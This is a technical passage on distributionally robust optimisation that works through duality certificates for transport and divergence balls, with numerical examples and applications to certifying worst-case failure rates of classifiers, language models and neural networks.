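| 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 0.6667 | 0.4222 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.4400 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.4667 |

Every row gives a valid certificate. A multiplier of 2/3 gives the tightest one, 0.2 + 0.6667/3 = 0.4222. The last row is the Lipschitz bound.

The cones at β = 2/3 also show where a witness's mass must be. The cone of the point at 2 touches the loss only at 2, so its mass stays there. The cone of the point at 0.5 touches the loss only at 0, so all its mass moves to 0, which uses 0.5/3 = 0.1667 of the budget. The cone of the point at 1.5 touches the loss at both 0 and 1.5, so its mass may split between them. The remaining budget of 0.1333 moves a mass of 0.1333/1.5 = 0.0889 from 1.5 to 0.

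| Destination | Mass | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3333 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.0889 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.2444 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.3333 | 2 |

The mass at 0 is 0.4222 and has loss 1, and the rest has loss 0. The expected loss therefore equals the certified bound.

The dual variable can be read as the increase in loss per unit of transport cost. Moving the point at 0.5 to 0 raises the loss by 1 per unit, moving mass from 1.5 to 0 raises it by 2/3, and moving it from 2 to 0 raises it by 1/2. An adversary makes the moves with the highest rates first, so the worst-case loss rises with ε in straight segments, each less steep than the one before.

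| ε | Best price β | Worst case | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| 0.3 | 2/3 | 0.422 | 0.467 |
| 0.6 | 2/3 | 0.622 | 0.767 |
| 1.0 | 1/2 | 0.833 | 1.167 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.667 |

The Lipschitz bound assumes that the loss rises at its highest rate over the whole budget. At larger radii the bound exceeds 1, although no allowed margin has a loss above 1. It would be exact if margins could be negative, because moving the point at 0.5 to −0.4 would by itself raise the average loss to 1.4/3 = 0.4667. The support constraint, which rules out negative margins, therefore accounts for the whole difference of 0.0444 between the bound and the worst case.

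The limit applies to the average move, so this guarantee differs from one that limits every move. If each margin could fall by at most 0.3, the worst average loss would be only 0.8/3 = 0.2667. Under the average limit, the adversary can leave two thirds of a data point in place and use the movement this saves on the rest. Gao and Kleywegt relate the two kinds of guarantee by splitting each data point into K equal copies and moving each copy whole. With ε = 0.3, the worst average loss is then 0.3333 for K = 1, 0.3833 for K = 2 and exactly 0.4222 for K = 15.

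### Why the best bound is exact

*A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) gives a short proof that the best bound equals the worst case. The proof treats W as a function of the radius ε. W never falls as ε grows, and mixing plans shows that W is concave, just as mixing distributions showed concavity for moment limits.

For a fixed β, the largest value of W(ε) − βε over all radii equals the largest expectation of g(z) − βd(z, ẑ) over all plans. The data points no longer share a limit on total movement, so this expression can be maximised separately for each one, and the result is the average of the suprema in the dual. This average is also the height at zero radius of the lowest line of slope β that never falls below W. Because W is concave, it is the lower envelope of these lines for ε > 0, so minimising their height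 at ε over β gives W(ε). This proof amounts to taking the conjugate of −W twice.

For a finite sample, it follows immediately that the worst case can be computed separately for each data point. For a continuous reference distribution, this step requires what Zhang and colleagues call the interchangeability principle, which says that the average of the pointwise suprema equals the supremum of the average over all plans for moving the points. They prove that the dual formula holds at every positive radius if and only if g − βd satisfies this principle for every β > 0.

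The minimum over β is also attained whenever ε is positive and W is finite. Leaving the sample unmoved uses none of the budget, and this slack keeps the near-optimal values of β bounded.

The formula can fail at ε = 0. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, all the data lie at 0, and the loss is 0 there but 1 everywhere else. The worst case is 0 at radius 0 and 1 at every positive radius, while the dual value is 1 at every radius. The worst case approaches the average loss as ε shrinks if the increase in loss from any move is at most φ(d), where φ is a continuous concave function with φ(0) = 0. A loss that jumps right next to a data point violates this condition, and then even a tiny radius makes the worst case much larger than the sample average.

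### A failure probability without convexity

Because the argument mixes plans and not inputs, the inputs need not form a convex set. Let the inputs be prompts, let the cost be the number of edited words, and let the loss be 1 if the model fails on a prompt and 0 otherwise. If the nearest failing prompt is r_k edits away from data point k, the supremum in the dual is max(0, 1 − βr_k). The worst-case failure probability is then

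$$\min_{\beta \ge 0} \left\{ \beta\varepsilon + \frac1N \sum_{k=1}^N \max(0,\, 1 - \beta r_k) \right\}.$$

Suppose a model passes 100 test prompts, of which 10 are two edits from a failure and 90 are five edits away. With an average budget of ε = 0.1 edits, β = 1/2 certifies a failure probability of at most 0.05. In the witness that attains this bound, the adversary moves half of the mass on the 10 vulnerable prompts to failures. With ε = 0.3, the adversary can move all of that mass and use the remaining budget on the other 90 prompts. The best β is then 1/5, and the worst-case failure probability is 0.12.

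The first certificate is Markov's inequality applied to the number of edits, since every failure takes at least two edits and the average number of edits is at most 0.1. It remains valid if the r_k are replaced by lower bounds. But finding those bounds can be very hard, because it requires ruling out failures among all nearby prompts. The duality reduces the search over distributions to a search over one dual variable, but it doesn't make the search around each data point easier.

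### Concave pieces and a finite convex program

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn make the searches around the data points tractable by assuming that the cost is a norm, the support S is closed and convex, and g is the pointwise maximum of I concave functions g_i. As in the moment case, each −g_i must be proper and closed, and no g_i may equal −∞ on all of S.

The derivation begins with the dual norm. If ‖y‖∗ ≤ β, then y·(z − ẑ_k) is at least −β‖z − ẑ_k‖, so

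$$g_i(z) - \beta\|z-\hat z_k\| \le g_i(z) + y\cdot(z-\hat z_k).$$

A bound on the right-hand side for one such y therefore bounds the left-hand side for every z. The supremum of g_i(z) + y·z over S is a conjugate, which the sum rule splits into a part for the loss and a part for the support. With δ*_S again denoting the support function of S, the upper-bound program is

$$\begin{aligned}
\inf \;\; & \beta\varepsilon + \frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N \alpha_k \\
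\text{subject to}\;\; & (-g_i)^*(y_{ik}-w_{ik}) + \delta_S^*(w_{ik}) - y_{ik}\cdot\hat z_k \le \alpha_k, \\
& \|y_{ik}\|_* \le \beta \qquad \text{for all } i \text{ and } k .
\end{aligned}$$

For the piece 1 − m of the hinge loss, the conjugate is finite only at slope 1, where its value is 1, so y − w = 1. The support m ≥ 0 requires w ≤ 0 and then adds nothing to the constraint, which becomes 1 − y m̂_k ≤ α_k with y no larger than β or 1. At β = 2/3 the best choice is y = 2/3 and w = −1/3, which gives the α_k in the earlier table. Without the support constraint, w would have to be 0, so y would be 1 and β would have to be at least 1.

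The size of the program grows in proportion to the number of data points. With 1,000 data points, 10 coordinates and a loss with two pieces, it has 41,001 variables. But the data points share only the variable β, so a solver can handle them largely in parallel. The program is linear if the loss is piecewise affine, the support has flat sides, and the transport cost is either the sum of the coordinate changes or the largest of them.

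The corresponding worst-case-distribution program again replaces a product of variables with a single variable. Let p_ik be the mass that leaves data point k for piece i, and let v_ik be that mass times its displacement. The program is

$$\begin{aligned}
\sup \;\; & \sum_{k=1}^N\sum_{i=1}^I p_{ik}\, g_i\!\left(\hat z_k + \frac{v_{ik}}{p_{ik}}\right) \\
\text{subject to}\;\; & \sum_{i=1}^I p_{ik} = \frac1N \;\text{ for each } k, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^N\sum_{i=1}^I \|v_{ik}\| \le \varepsilon, \\
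& \hat z_k + \frac{v_{ik}}{p_{ik}} \in S, \qquad p_{ik} \ge 0 .
\end{aligned}$$

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn require v_ik = 0 whenever p_ik = 0, so every feasible solution describes an actual distribution in the ball. They prove that both programs have the same value as the worst case for every ε ≥ 0.

If the pieces are not concave, the upper-bound program still gives a valid bound, but it may be loose. Zhen and colleagues extend both programs from norms to general convex costs, such as powers of a norm, and derive them from the same finite duality they use for moment sets.

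### What the different proofs assume

The table follows a comparison by Zhang and colleagues of the assumptions behind five duality results.

| Source | Cost | Loss | Reference distribution | Method of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn | norm | finitely many concave pieces | data sample | duality for moment problems |
| Blanchet and Murthy | lower semicontinuous | upper semicontinuous | any | approximation by compact sets |
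| Gao and Kleywegt | power of a distance | any measurable | any | construction of nearly worst distributions |
| Zhen and colleagues | convex | finitely many concave pieces | data sample | Slater condition |
| Zhang and colleagues | any measurable | any measurable | any that meets the interchangeability principle | conjugate of a function of ε |

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, and Zhen and colleagues, make the strongest assumptions, which let them derive programs that a standard solver can handle. The other three results establish the dual formula but do not reformulate its inner suprema.

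Blanchet and Murthy needed a different kind of generality because their inputs are whole functions, namely random paths such as an insurer's reserves over time. They argue that the proof in Gao and Kleywegt's 2016 paper implicitly relies on closed balls being compact, which is false in spaces of such functions. Zhang and colleagues later describe the two results as similarly general. The disagreement doesn't matter for inputs with finitely many coordinates, where closed balls are compact.

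For a fixed model, the general formula gives a sound certificate with any upper bound on each supremum. Using the concave pieces is one way to get such a bound. It suits a small piecewise linear score, but a neural network rarely has this form with a manageable number of pieces.

### When the worst case is a norm penalty

For a linear loss g(z) = a·z + b with no support constraint, the dual has a closed form. If ‖a‖∗ is greater than β, moving far enough makes a·z − β‖z − ẑ_k‖ as large as we like. Otherwise staying put is best. The cheapest valid price is therefore β = ‖a‖∗, and

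$$W(\varepsilon) = \frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N g(\hat z_k) + \varepsilon\,\|a\|_* .$$

The choice of norm determines which moves are cheap. Here are the penalties for a = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1.

| Cost of a move | Dual norm of a | Penalty | Worst shift of every data point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | 5 | 0.5 | (0.06, −0.08) |
| Largest coordinate change | 7 | 0.7 | (0.1, −0.1) |
| Sum of coordinate changes | 4 | 0.4 | (0, −0.1) |

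If d is the square of a norm, the penalty is still the radius times the dual norm. Each supremum exceeds g(ẑ_k) by ‖a‖∗²/(4β), and minimising βε + ‖a‖∗²/(4β) over β gives a total penalty of √ε‖a‖∗, where √ε is the 2-Wasserstein radius.

When the loss is a maximum of several affine pieces and S is the whole space, the penalty under a norm cost is ε times the largest dual norm among the pieces' slopes. For a linear classifier with weights a, trained with the hinge loss on data whose features may move but whose labels may not, the worst-case loss is the average hinge loss plus ε‖a‖∗. Minimising this sum over a is the same as ordinary training with a norm penalty, or regulariser, which is commonly used to reduce overfitting. Kuhn and colleagues cite work since 2009 that explains several popular regularisers as protection against a worst-case distribution. An evaluator with a finished linear model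 can therefore obtain an exact certificate by computing one norm.

### When no distribution is worst

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example with a single data point at 0, the loss max(0, z − 1) and a cost of |z| for moving mass from 0 to z. Limiting the average cost is the same as limiting the mean of a nonnegative score, so this is the harm-score problem in which mass escaped to infinity. The worst-case expected loss is ε, and no distribution reaches it.

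The cone |z| touches the loss only at 0. A worst-case distribution would have to keep all its mass at 0, where the loss is 0, and also use its whole budget.

Squaring the cost removes the problem. The curve z²/4 stays above the loss and touches it at 0 and 2, so β = 1/4 certifies a bound of ε/4. For ε = 0.3, the bound is 0.075, and an adversary reaches it by moving a mass of 0.075 from 0 to 2, at a total cost of exactly 0.3. Moving mass further out does not help the adversary, because the cost now grows faster than the loss.

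If the loss grows faster than the cost, the worst case is infinite. For the loss z² and cost |z|, moving probability mass ε/t to the point t gives an expected loss of εt, which grows without limit as t increases. Reducing the radius doesn't help, because the worst-case loss W is concave and never decreases as the radius grows, so it is either finite at every radius or infinite at every positive one. An evaluator should check that the loss doesn't grow faster than the cost before calibrating ε.

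Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that a worst-case distribution exists if S is closed and bounded or if the loss has a single concave piece. If S is bounded, mass cannot move off to infinity. If the loss has a single piece, the mass of 1/N at each data point stays together, and the finite budget limits how far it can move.

### Restricting the moves

A transport ball may allow changes that can't happen in practice. Zhang and colleagues allow infinite costs, so the same theory applies when we rule out a move by giving it infinite cost. For the linear loss with a = (3, −4) and Euclidean cost, fixing the second coordinate reduces the penalty at ε = 0.1 from 0.5 to 0.3.

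van Maarschalkerwaart, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems*, apply this idea to systems that reconstruct an image from noisy measurements. They hold the true image fixed and let only the measurement change. Their framework also covers restrictions on the whole distribution of destinations, such as a requirement that the noise be Gaussian, which infinite costs on single moves can't express. They prove strong duality for such sets, extending Blanchet and Murthy's result. They also derive an upper bound that penalises the Lipschitz constant of the reconstruction. This bound is less conservative than the one for unrestricted transport when the reconstruction problem is well-posed.

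In *Distributionally Robust Risk Evaluation with Low-Rank Perturbations*, Zhu, Wu and Xie (2026) study a fixed model whose inputs are matrices, such as electricity demand by region and hour. They require every displacement to combine a few row and column patterns that all data points share. This restriction can only lower the worst case or leave it unchanged, and they bound the difference, which they call excluded risk. A certificate for the restricted ball doesn't cover the excluded risk, so its usefulness depends on how well the chosen patterns describe real changes.

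They also prove that, with transport, the gap between certificate and witness splits into two parts, as in the Markov example. One part is the unused budget times its dual multiplier, and the other is the loss from moving mass to suboptimal destinations. The same decomposition holds for the three margins, with the certificate at β = 2/3.

| Candidate witness | Expected loss | Unused budget × price | Inferior destinations | Gap to 0.4222 |
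|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move only the point at 0.5 to 0 | 0.3333 | 0.0889 | 0 | 0.0889 |
| Then move mass 0.0667 from 2 to 0 | 0.4000 | 0 | 0.0222 | 0.0222 |
| Move mass 0.0889 from 1.5 instead | 0.4222 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For losses that are not concave, Zhu and colleagues subtract a quadratic term large enough to make the search concave. This is equivalent to considering only dual multipliers above a certain level, so the result is still an upper bound. At every step, their algorithm reports an interval that contains the worst case under this restriction. The interval may not shrink to zero if the best multiplier lies below that level.

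### Combining several samples

An evaluator with several data sources can build a ball around each and keep only the distributions that lie in all of them. Suppose one source points to inputs near 0 and another to inputs near 1. The ambiguity set then contains the distributions for which the means of |z| and |z − 1| are both at most 0.6. Let the loss be |z − 0.5|.

Either ball alone has a worst case of 1.1, which a point mass at −0.6 reaches in the first ball and one at 1.6 in the second. For the intersection, the inequality

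$$|z-0.5| \le \tfrac12 |z| + \tfrac12 |z-1|$$

certifies a bound of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Equal masses at −0.1 and 1.1 satisfy both limits and have an expected loss of exactly 0.6. The certificate splits the loss into two parts and bounds each part with a different source.

Finding the best split takes much more computation as the samples grow. Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that the known exact programs for balls around samples grow with the product of the sample sizes, so three samples of 1,000 points each produce a billion combinations. They also cite a 2026 result by Rychener and colleagues that even deciding whether several 2-Wasserstein balls have a distribution in common is NP-hard when the number of balls and the dimension can both grow.

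Şen and colleagues rewrite the exact problem as a sum of separate worst cases, one for each source, linked only by multipliers that are functions of the input. They then consider only affine functions. This leaves fewer certificates to search, so the bound is still valid but may be loose, and the size of the problem grows only with the total number of data points. The bound is exact for quadratic losses over 2-Wasserstein balls around Gaussian distributions. In their portfolio, newsvendor and classification experiments, it was close to the exact value wherever they could compute it. They also prove that the bound is tighter than the one from a single ball around a mixture of the sources, which gives an evaluator with several imperfect samples a good reason not to pool them.

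## How is the worst case computed when data points are only re-weighted?

An evaluator can also keep every test input fixed and change only its weight, within a limit on the divergence from the original weights. The worst-case expected loss over this divergence ball is the minimum of a convex function of two numbers, a level η and a multiplier β. Computing it requires only the model's losses on the test inputs, and the loss can have any shape. But re-weighting gives no weight to inputs outside the sample, so under the most common divergences, a model with no observed failures gets a certified failure rate of zero.

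### A budget for changing the weights

Let the reference distribution put mass 1/N on each of N test inputs ẑ_k. A re-weighting multiplies the mass at ẑ_k by a density ratio u_k. It is a probability distribution if no ratio is negative and the ratios average 1. A φ-divergence charges φ(u_k) for each ratio, where φ is a closed convex function with φ(1) = 0 and φ(u) = +∞ for negative u. The divergence is the average charge, and the worst case is

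$$W(\rho) = \sup_{u \ge 0} \left\{ \frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N u_k\, g(\hat z_k) \;:\; \frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N u_k = 1,\;\; \frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N \varphi(u_k) \le \rho \right\}.$$

This is already a finite convex program, with one unknown for each test input. For a general reference distribution, expectations replace the averages.

Attach a multiplier η to the condition that the ratios average 1 and a price β ≥ 0 to the budget. The Lagrangian then splits into one small problem for each data point, which is to maximise u(g(ẑ_k) − η) − βφ(u) over u. The answer is the conjugate of βφ at g(ẑ_k) − η, which is the perspective of φ*. The upper-bound program is therefore

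$$\inf_{\eta,\;\beta\ge0} \left\{ \eta + \beta\rho + \frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N \beta\,\varphi^*\!\left(\frac{g(\hat z_k)-\eta}{\beta}\right) \right\}.$$

Any η and β that give a finite value certify an upper bound on the worst case. By the definition of the conjugate, u_k(g(ẑ_k) − η) is at most βφ(u_k) plus the k-th term of the sum. Averaging over k gives the bound.

When data points are only re-weighted, the worst case depends on g only through its known values at the N data points, so the same calculation works for a linear score and for a language model that the evaluator can only query. Moment sets and transport balls required a search over inputs, which was tractable only for losses of a suitable shape.

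The next table lists some common choices of φ. Kuhn and colleagues tabulate all of them except the cap on the density ratio, whose conjugate is the support function of the interval from 0 to c.

| Divergence | φ(u) for u ≥ 0 | φ*(t) | Slope of φ at infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | u log u − u + 1 | eᵗ − 1 | ∞ |
| Pearson χ² | (u − 1)² | max(t/2 + 1, 0)² − 1 | ∞ |
| Density ratio at most c | 0 if u ≤ c, otherwise +∞ | c·max(t, 0) | ∞ |
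| Total variation | half the distance from u to 1 | max(t, −1/2) if t ≤ 1/2, otherwise +∞ | 1/2 |
| Likelihood | −log u + u − 1 | −log(1 − t) if t < 1, otherwise +∞ | 1 |
| Neyman χ² | (u − 1)²/u | 2 − 2√(1 − t) if t ≤ 1, otherwise +∞ | 1 |

### Kullback-Leibler divergence

For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the best level has a closed form. Setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives η = β log E[exp(g/β)], where the expectation is under the reference distribution. Substituting this leaves a minimisation over the price alone:

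$$W(\rho) = \inf_{\beta > 0} \left\{ \beta\rho + \beta \log \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{g(z)/\beta}\right] \right\}.$$

Suppose a model fails on 2 per cent of a test distribution, the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and ρ = 0.1. The expectation is then 0.98 + 0.02e^{1/β}. Each row below gives a valid certificate.

| β | Certified failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.160 |
| 0.4 | 0.121 |
| 0.558 | 0.109 |
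| 1 | 0.134 |
| 2 | 0.226 |

The best certificate has β ≈ 0.558 and bounds the failure rate at about 10.9 per cent. Its witness weights each input in proportion to exp(g/β), which multiplies the mass of failing inputs by 5.45 and that of passing inputs by 0.909. The failing mass therefore rises from 0.02 to 0.02 × 5.45 = 0.109, and the divergence is exactly equal to the radius, 0.1. β is the slope of the worst-case failure rate with respect to the radius, so raising the radius to 0.11 adds at most 0.0056 to the bound.

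At radii of 0.01, 0.5 and 1, the worst-case failure rates are 4.3, 27.4 and 42.7 per cent. At a radius of log 50 ≈ 3.91 or more, the worst-case rate is 100 per cent, because the budget is large enough to put all the probability mass on failures.

A radius of 0.1 means something different for each divergence. For Pearson's χ², a formula derived by Kuhn and colleagues implies that no re-weighting in a ball of radius ρ raises the expected loss by more than √(ρ × the variance of the loss under the reference distribution). In the example the variance is 0.0196, so the expected loss is at most 0.02 + √(0.1 × 0.0196), or about 6.4 per cent. An evaluator who copies a radius from work that uses another divergence may make a much stronger or weaker assumption than intended.

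### A cap on the density ratio

A cap is easier to interpret. It requires that no kind of input be more than c times as common in use as in testing. With this choice of φ, the budget no longer matters, the best price is β = 0, and the bound becomes

$$\inf_{\eta} \left\{ \eta + c\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(g(z)-\eta,\,0)\big] \right\}.$$

When the ratio is capped at c, the worst case is the conditional value-at-risk, the average loss over the worst 1/c of the reference distribution. For the model that fails on 2 per cent of inputs and a cap of 5, the worst fifth of the distribution contains all the failures, so the average loss over it is 0.02/0.2, or 10 per cent. Setting η = 0 in the dual certifies an upper bound of 5 × 0.02, which is also 10 per cent. The witness gives failing inputs a ratio of 5 and passing inputs a ratio of 0.9/0.98.

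The level η matters more when losses are graded. Suppose five test inputs have losses of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and the cap is 2.5. The worst 40 per cent consists of the last two inputs, whose average loss is 0.65. Any η between 0.2 and 0.4 certifies this value. For example, η = 0.3 gives 0.3 + 2.5 × (0.1 + 0.6)/5 = 0.65. The level acts as a threshold, with the witness assigning the maximum ratio to inputs with losses above it and no weight to those with losses below it.

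A cap of 5 and a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.1 give similar bounds here, but neither set contains the other. The Kullback-Leibler ball allows arbitrarily large ratios on sufficiently rare inputs, while a distribution that satisfies the cap can have a divergence of up to log 5 ≈ 1.61. A ball large enough to contain every such distribution would certify only 58 per cent, so an evaluator who can defend a cap should use it directly rather than convert it into a radius.

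### Radius zero

Leaving every weight unchanged uses none of the budget. *Emissions-Robust Portfolios* (2026), which applies this duality to investment decisions, uses the unchanged weights as its Slater point for every radius above 0. Kuhn and colleagues also require φ to be continuous at 1, so that a ratio of 1 lies in the interior of its domain. Under these conditions, the upper-bound program and the worst case have the same value, and a best certificate exists.

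At ρ = 0, the ball contains only the reference distribution for every divergence in the table except the cap. For a finite sample, the primal and dual values still agree, because ratios that are nonnegative and average 1 can't exceed N, so the feasible region is bounded. But there may be no best certificate. In the Kullback-Leibler example, β = 10 certifies a failure rate of 2.10 per cent and β = 100 certifies 2.01 per cent, but no finite β certifies exactly 2 per cent. With total variation, η = 1/2 and β = 1 certify exactly 2 per cent.

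### Failures that the sample does not contain

If the model passes every test, all the losses are 0. The Kullback-Leibler bound is then βρ, which falls to 0 as β does. Under a cap, setting η = 0 also gives a bound of 0. The certified worst case is therefore 0 for any radius, cap or test set size.

The certificate is correct for its ambiguity set, but that set contains only distributions over inputs in the test set. If users' inputs follow a continuous distribution, that distribution is at infinite Kullback-Leibler divergence from every finite sample, so no finite radius includes it. In the earlier example of a model that fails on every Welsh request, re-weighting exposes the problem if 1 per cent of the test set is Welsh, but not if none of it is.

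The slope of φ at infinity determines whether a divergence can be extended to new inputs. Placing mass m where the reference distribution has none costs m times this slope. An infinite slope rules out any such move, which is the case for Kullback-Leibler, Pearson's χ² and the cap. Total variation, the likelihood divergence and Neyman's χ² have finite slopes, so a wider ambiguity set can include new inputs. The dual then gains one constraint,

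$$\eta + \kappa\beta \ge \sup_{z\in S} g(z),$$

where κ is the slope. The bound now depends on the largest loss anywhere on the support S. If the loss has no upper limit there, the worst case is infinite at every positive radius.

For a test set without failures, the distribution with failure rate m that diverges least from the test data multiplies the weight of every test input by 1 − m and places mass m on an unseen failing input. Its divergence is φ(1 − m) + κm. Setting this equal to ρ and solving for m gives the worst-case failure rate.

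| Divergence | Worst-case failure rate as a function of ρ | At ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler, Pearson χ² or a cap | 0 | 0 |
| Total variation | ρ | 10% |
| Likelihood | 1 − e^{−ρ} | 9.5% |
| Neyman χ² | ρ/(1 + ρ) | 9.1% |

For total variation, η = 1/2 and β = 1 certify the 10 per cent. These bounds assume that some input in S has loss 1, and they use no evidence about which unseen inputs fail. Kuhn and colleagues note that much of the literature uses a restricted version of these sets, introduced by Ben-Tal and co-workers in 2013, that excludes new inputs by definition. Under that version even total variation certifies zero, so evaluators have to know which version their software implements.

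The likelihood divergence has a statistical meaning that helps in choosing its radius ρ. When there are finitely many possible inputs, its ball contains the distributions under which the observed sample has at least a certain likelihood. For example, if a model passes 100 tests in a row and ρ = 0.03, the worst-case failure rate is 2.96 per cent. A model with that failure rate would pass 100 independent tests with probability e^{−3}, or about 5 per cent.

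A transport ball can cover failures that are absent from the data, because it lets probability mass move from a passing prompt to a failing one a few edits away. But certifying the worst case over the ball requires bounding the loss around every data point.

### Re-weighting in a search for prompts

*DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) uses a divergence ball to choose instructions for a language model. It builds on an earlier system, InstructZero, which feeds a short vector of numbers to Vicuna, an open-weight language model that turns the vector into a written instruction. ChatGPT then follows the instruction on a set of validation examples, and the share of correct answers is the score. InstructZero uses a statistical model of the scores so far to choose the next vector. This procedure, called Bayesian optimisation, is useful when each trial takes a lot of time or money.

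Li replaces the average score with a worst case over an ambiguity set of radius 0.1. For each task, the experiments use 5 examples to generate instructions and 20 to score them. The adversary in the algorithm re-weights tasks, two in each round, not individual inputs.

That detail matters because each input scores either 0 or 1. With such scores, the worst-case failure rate over a Kullback-Leibler ball depends on the sample only through its average failure rate, and it never falls when that average rises. Re-weighting individual examples would therefore give no reason to prefer an instruction with a lower average score. But a task's score is an average that can take many values, so re-weighting tasks can change which instruction has the best worst-case score.

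Over 32 tasks, mean accuracy rises from 0.719 with InstructZero to 0.756, with 18 improvements, 8 ties and 6 declines. English-to-German translation improves from 0.84 to 0.95, while accuracy on antonyms falls from 0.89 to 0.78. The paper's headline claim is that accuracy in rewriting informal text formally rises from 61.3 per cent to between 85 and 90 per cent, but its full table of results gives 0.63 and 0.68 for that task. The average gain of under 4 points seems safer to rely on. It is hard to attribute that gain to a particular ambiguity set, because the paper describes the set as a Kullback-Leibler ball in one place and as a Wasserstein (transport) ball in another.

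The search takes the worst case of an optimistic score, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to the predicted accuracy so that the search explores untried prompts. A guarantee would need a pessimistic score, so this procedure does not produce a certificate. An evaluator could still certify the chosen instruction afterwards. If its failure rate on formal rewriting is 32 per cent under the test distribution, the worst-case failure rate within a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.1 is 53.7 per cent.

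### A density-ratio bound for perturbed prompts

A cap on the density ratio plays a more direct part in work on harmless changes to prompts, such as typing errors or different numbering of answer options. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, represent each change as a random shift in a vector of the model's internal features. They don't know the distribution of these shifts, so they compare it with a uniform distribution on a box. They assume that the unknown distribution gives any part of the box at most c times its uniform probability, and that at most a mass τ lies outside. For any failure event A, it follows that

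$$P(A) \le c\,P_{\text{uniform}}(A) + \tau .$$

The first term is the certificate that the cap on density ratios gives when η = 0. If the model fails on 2 per cent of the uniform distribution, with c = 5 and τ = 0.01, the bound is 11 per cent. The uniform reference covers every point in the box, which a re-weighted sample does not, and the bound counts everything outside the box as a failure.

The difficulty is finding a small c. If the true density is twice the uniform density in each of 20 independent directions, c is 2²⁰, or about a million. For linear classifiers, Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by considering only one direction for each pair of competing answers.

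They then bound the uniform failure probability using the margin, which is the distance from the prompt's features to the boundary where the answer becomes wrong. One version of their theorem requires the margin plus its average shift to exceed √(2 log(c/(q − τ))) times the largest shift anywhere in the box, where q is the target failure rate.

The experiments set q at 10 per cent. Since c can't be below 1 − τ, the multiple is at least √(2 log 10), or about 2.15. The average shift is at most the largest shift, so the margin must be at least 1.15 times the largest shift. At that distance no change inside the box can cause an error, and the failure rate is at most τ for any c. The theorem's alternative condition, which also uses the variance, is even stricter when q is 10 per cent. For these two conditions, a per-input check would therefore certify at least as many prompts without any assumption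 about density ratios.

The assumption is also false if taken literally. A prompt of limited length has finitely many variants, so its shifts form a finite set of points. A continuous uniform distribution gives these points probability zero, so no finite c satisfies the inequality. This reverses the support problem of a re-weighted sample, because here the reference is continuous and the unknown distribution is discrete. The proof needs the inequality only for failure events, so assuming it for those events would be enough.

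The experiments test three open-weight models on classification tasks, with 200 examples per task and 200 variants of each example. Zhou and colleagues also correct the models by predicting how much the changes shift the output scores and subtracting the predicted shift. The table averages results over tasks for format changes, using a certificate based on Chebyshev's inequality. The guaranteed accuracy applies to new examples with changed formats.

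| Model | Examples certified | After correction | Guaranteed accuracy | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 7.9% | 17.4% | 0.4% | 8.4% |
| Olmo 7B | 8.9% | 36.4% | 3.7% | 22.9% |
| Qwen 8B | 9.4% | 55.7% | 2.0% | 37.9% |

Part of the gap between the certified share and the guaranteed accuracy comes from the small hold-out set. With 30 held-out examples for each task, the guarantee could not exceed 68 per cent even if every example were certified. In the tests, the model classified changed versions of certified examples almost perfectly, so the certificates are conservative for the changes tried. But Zhou and colleagues estimate the ends of each interval from half of the changed prompts and test on the other half. The guarantee therefore depends on an estimated range and an assumed bound on density ratios, and duality cannot be used to check either.

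## Does the reduction still work when the model is a neural network?

The reduction partly works for a neural network. The formula for the worst case over a transport ball still holds, as it does for almost any loss, but evaluating it means finding the maximum of a non-convex function around every data point. ReLU networks also have an exact finite convex program, but it is usually far too large to solve. An evaluator can instead replace each maximum with an upper bound, which gives a valid but looser certificate. Approximating the maximum is faster still but gives no certificate.

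### What a network changes

At a price β, a certificate for a transport ball needs a number α_k for each data point that is at least

$$\sup_{z \in S}\,[\, g(z) - \beta\, d(z,\hat z_k) \,].$$

For a neural network, this supremum is the hard part. Moment sets have the same difficulty, because they require the supremum of g − β·h. Divergence balls avoid it because they need only the losses at the data points.

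Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies an activation function to every entry. A common activation function is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which is convex. The next layer may multiply some of these convex outputs by negative numbers, which makes them concave, and then add them to others that are still convex. The resulting function generally has many separate peaks, and a search that only moves uphill can stop at any of them.

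### One concave piece for every region

If we fix which ReLU units are active, the network is an affine function of its input. The inputs that produce a given pattern of active units form a convex region with flat sides. Let g_i equal the network's output on region i and −∞ elsewhere. Each g_i is closed and concave, and the network's output is the maximum of the g_i, so the programs of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn apply without approximation.

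The loss function applied to the network's outputs has to preserve this form. The hinge loss and the absolute error do, because they are piecewise affine. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is a convex function of the outputs, so it generally isn't concave even within a single region. One would first have to approximate it from above.

The number of regions is the obstacle. With d inputs and one hidden layer of n units, each unit switches on or off at a hyperplane, and n hyperplanes cut the space into at most

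$$\sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{n}{j}$$

regions. That is 137 for 16 units and 2 inputs, which a computer can easily handle. For 100 units and 10 inputs it is about 19 trillion.

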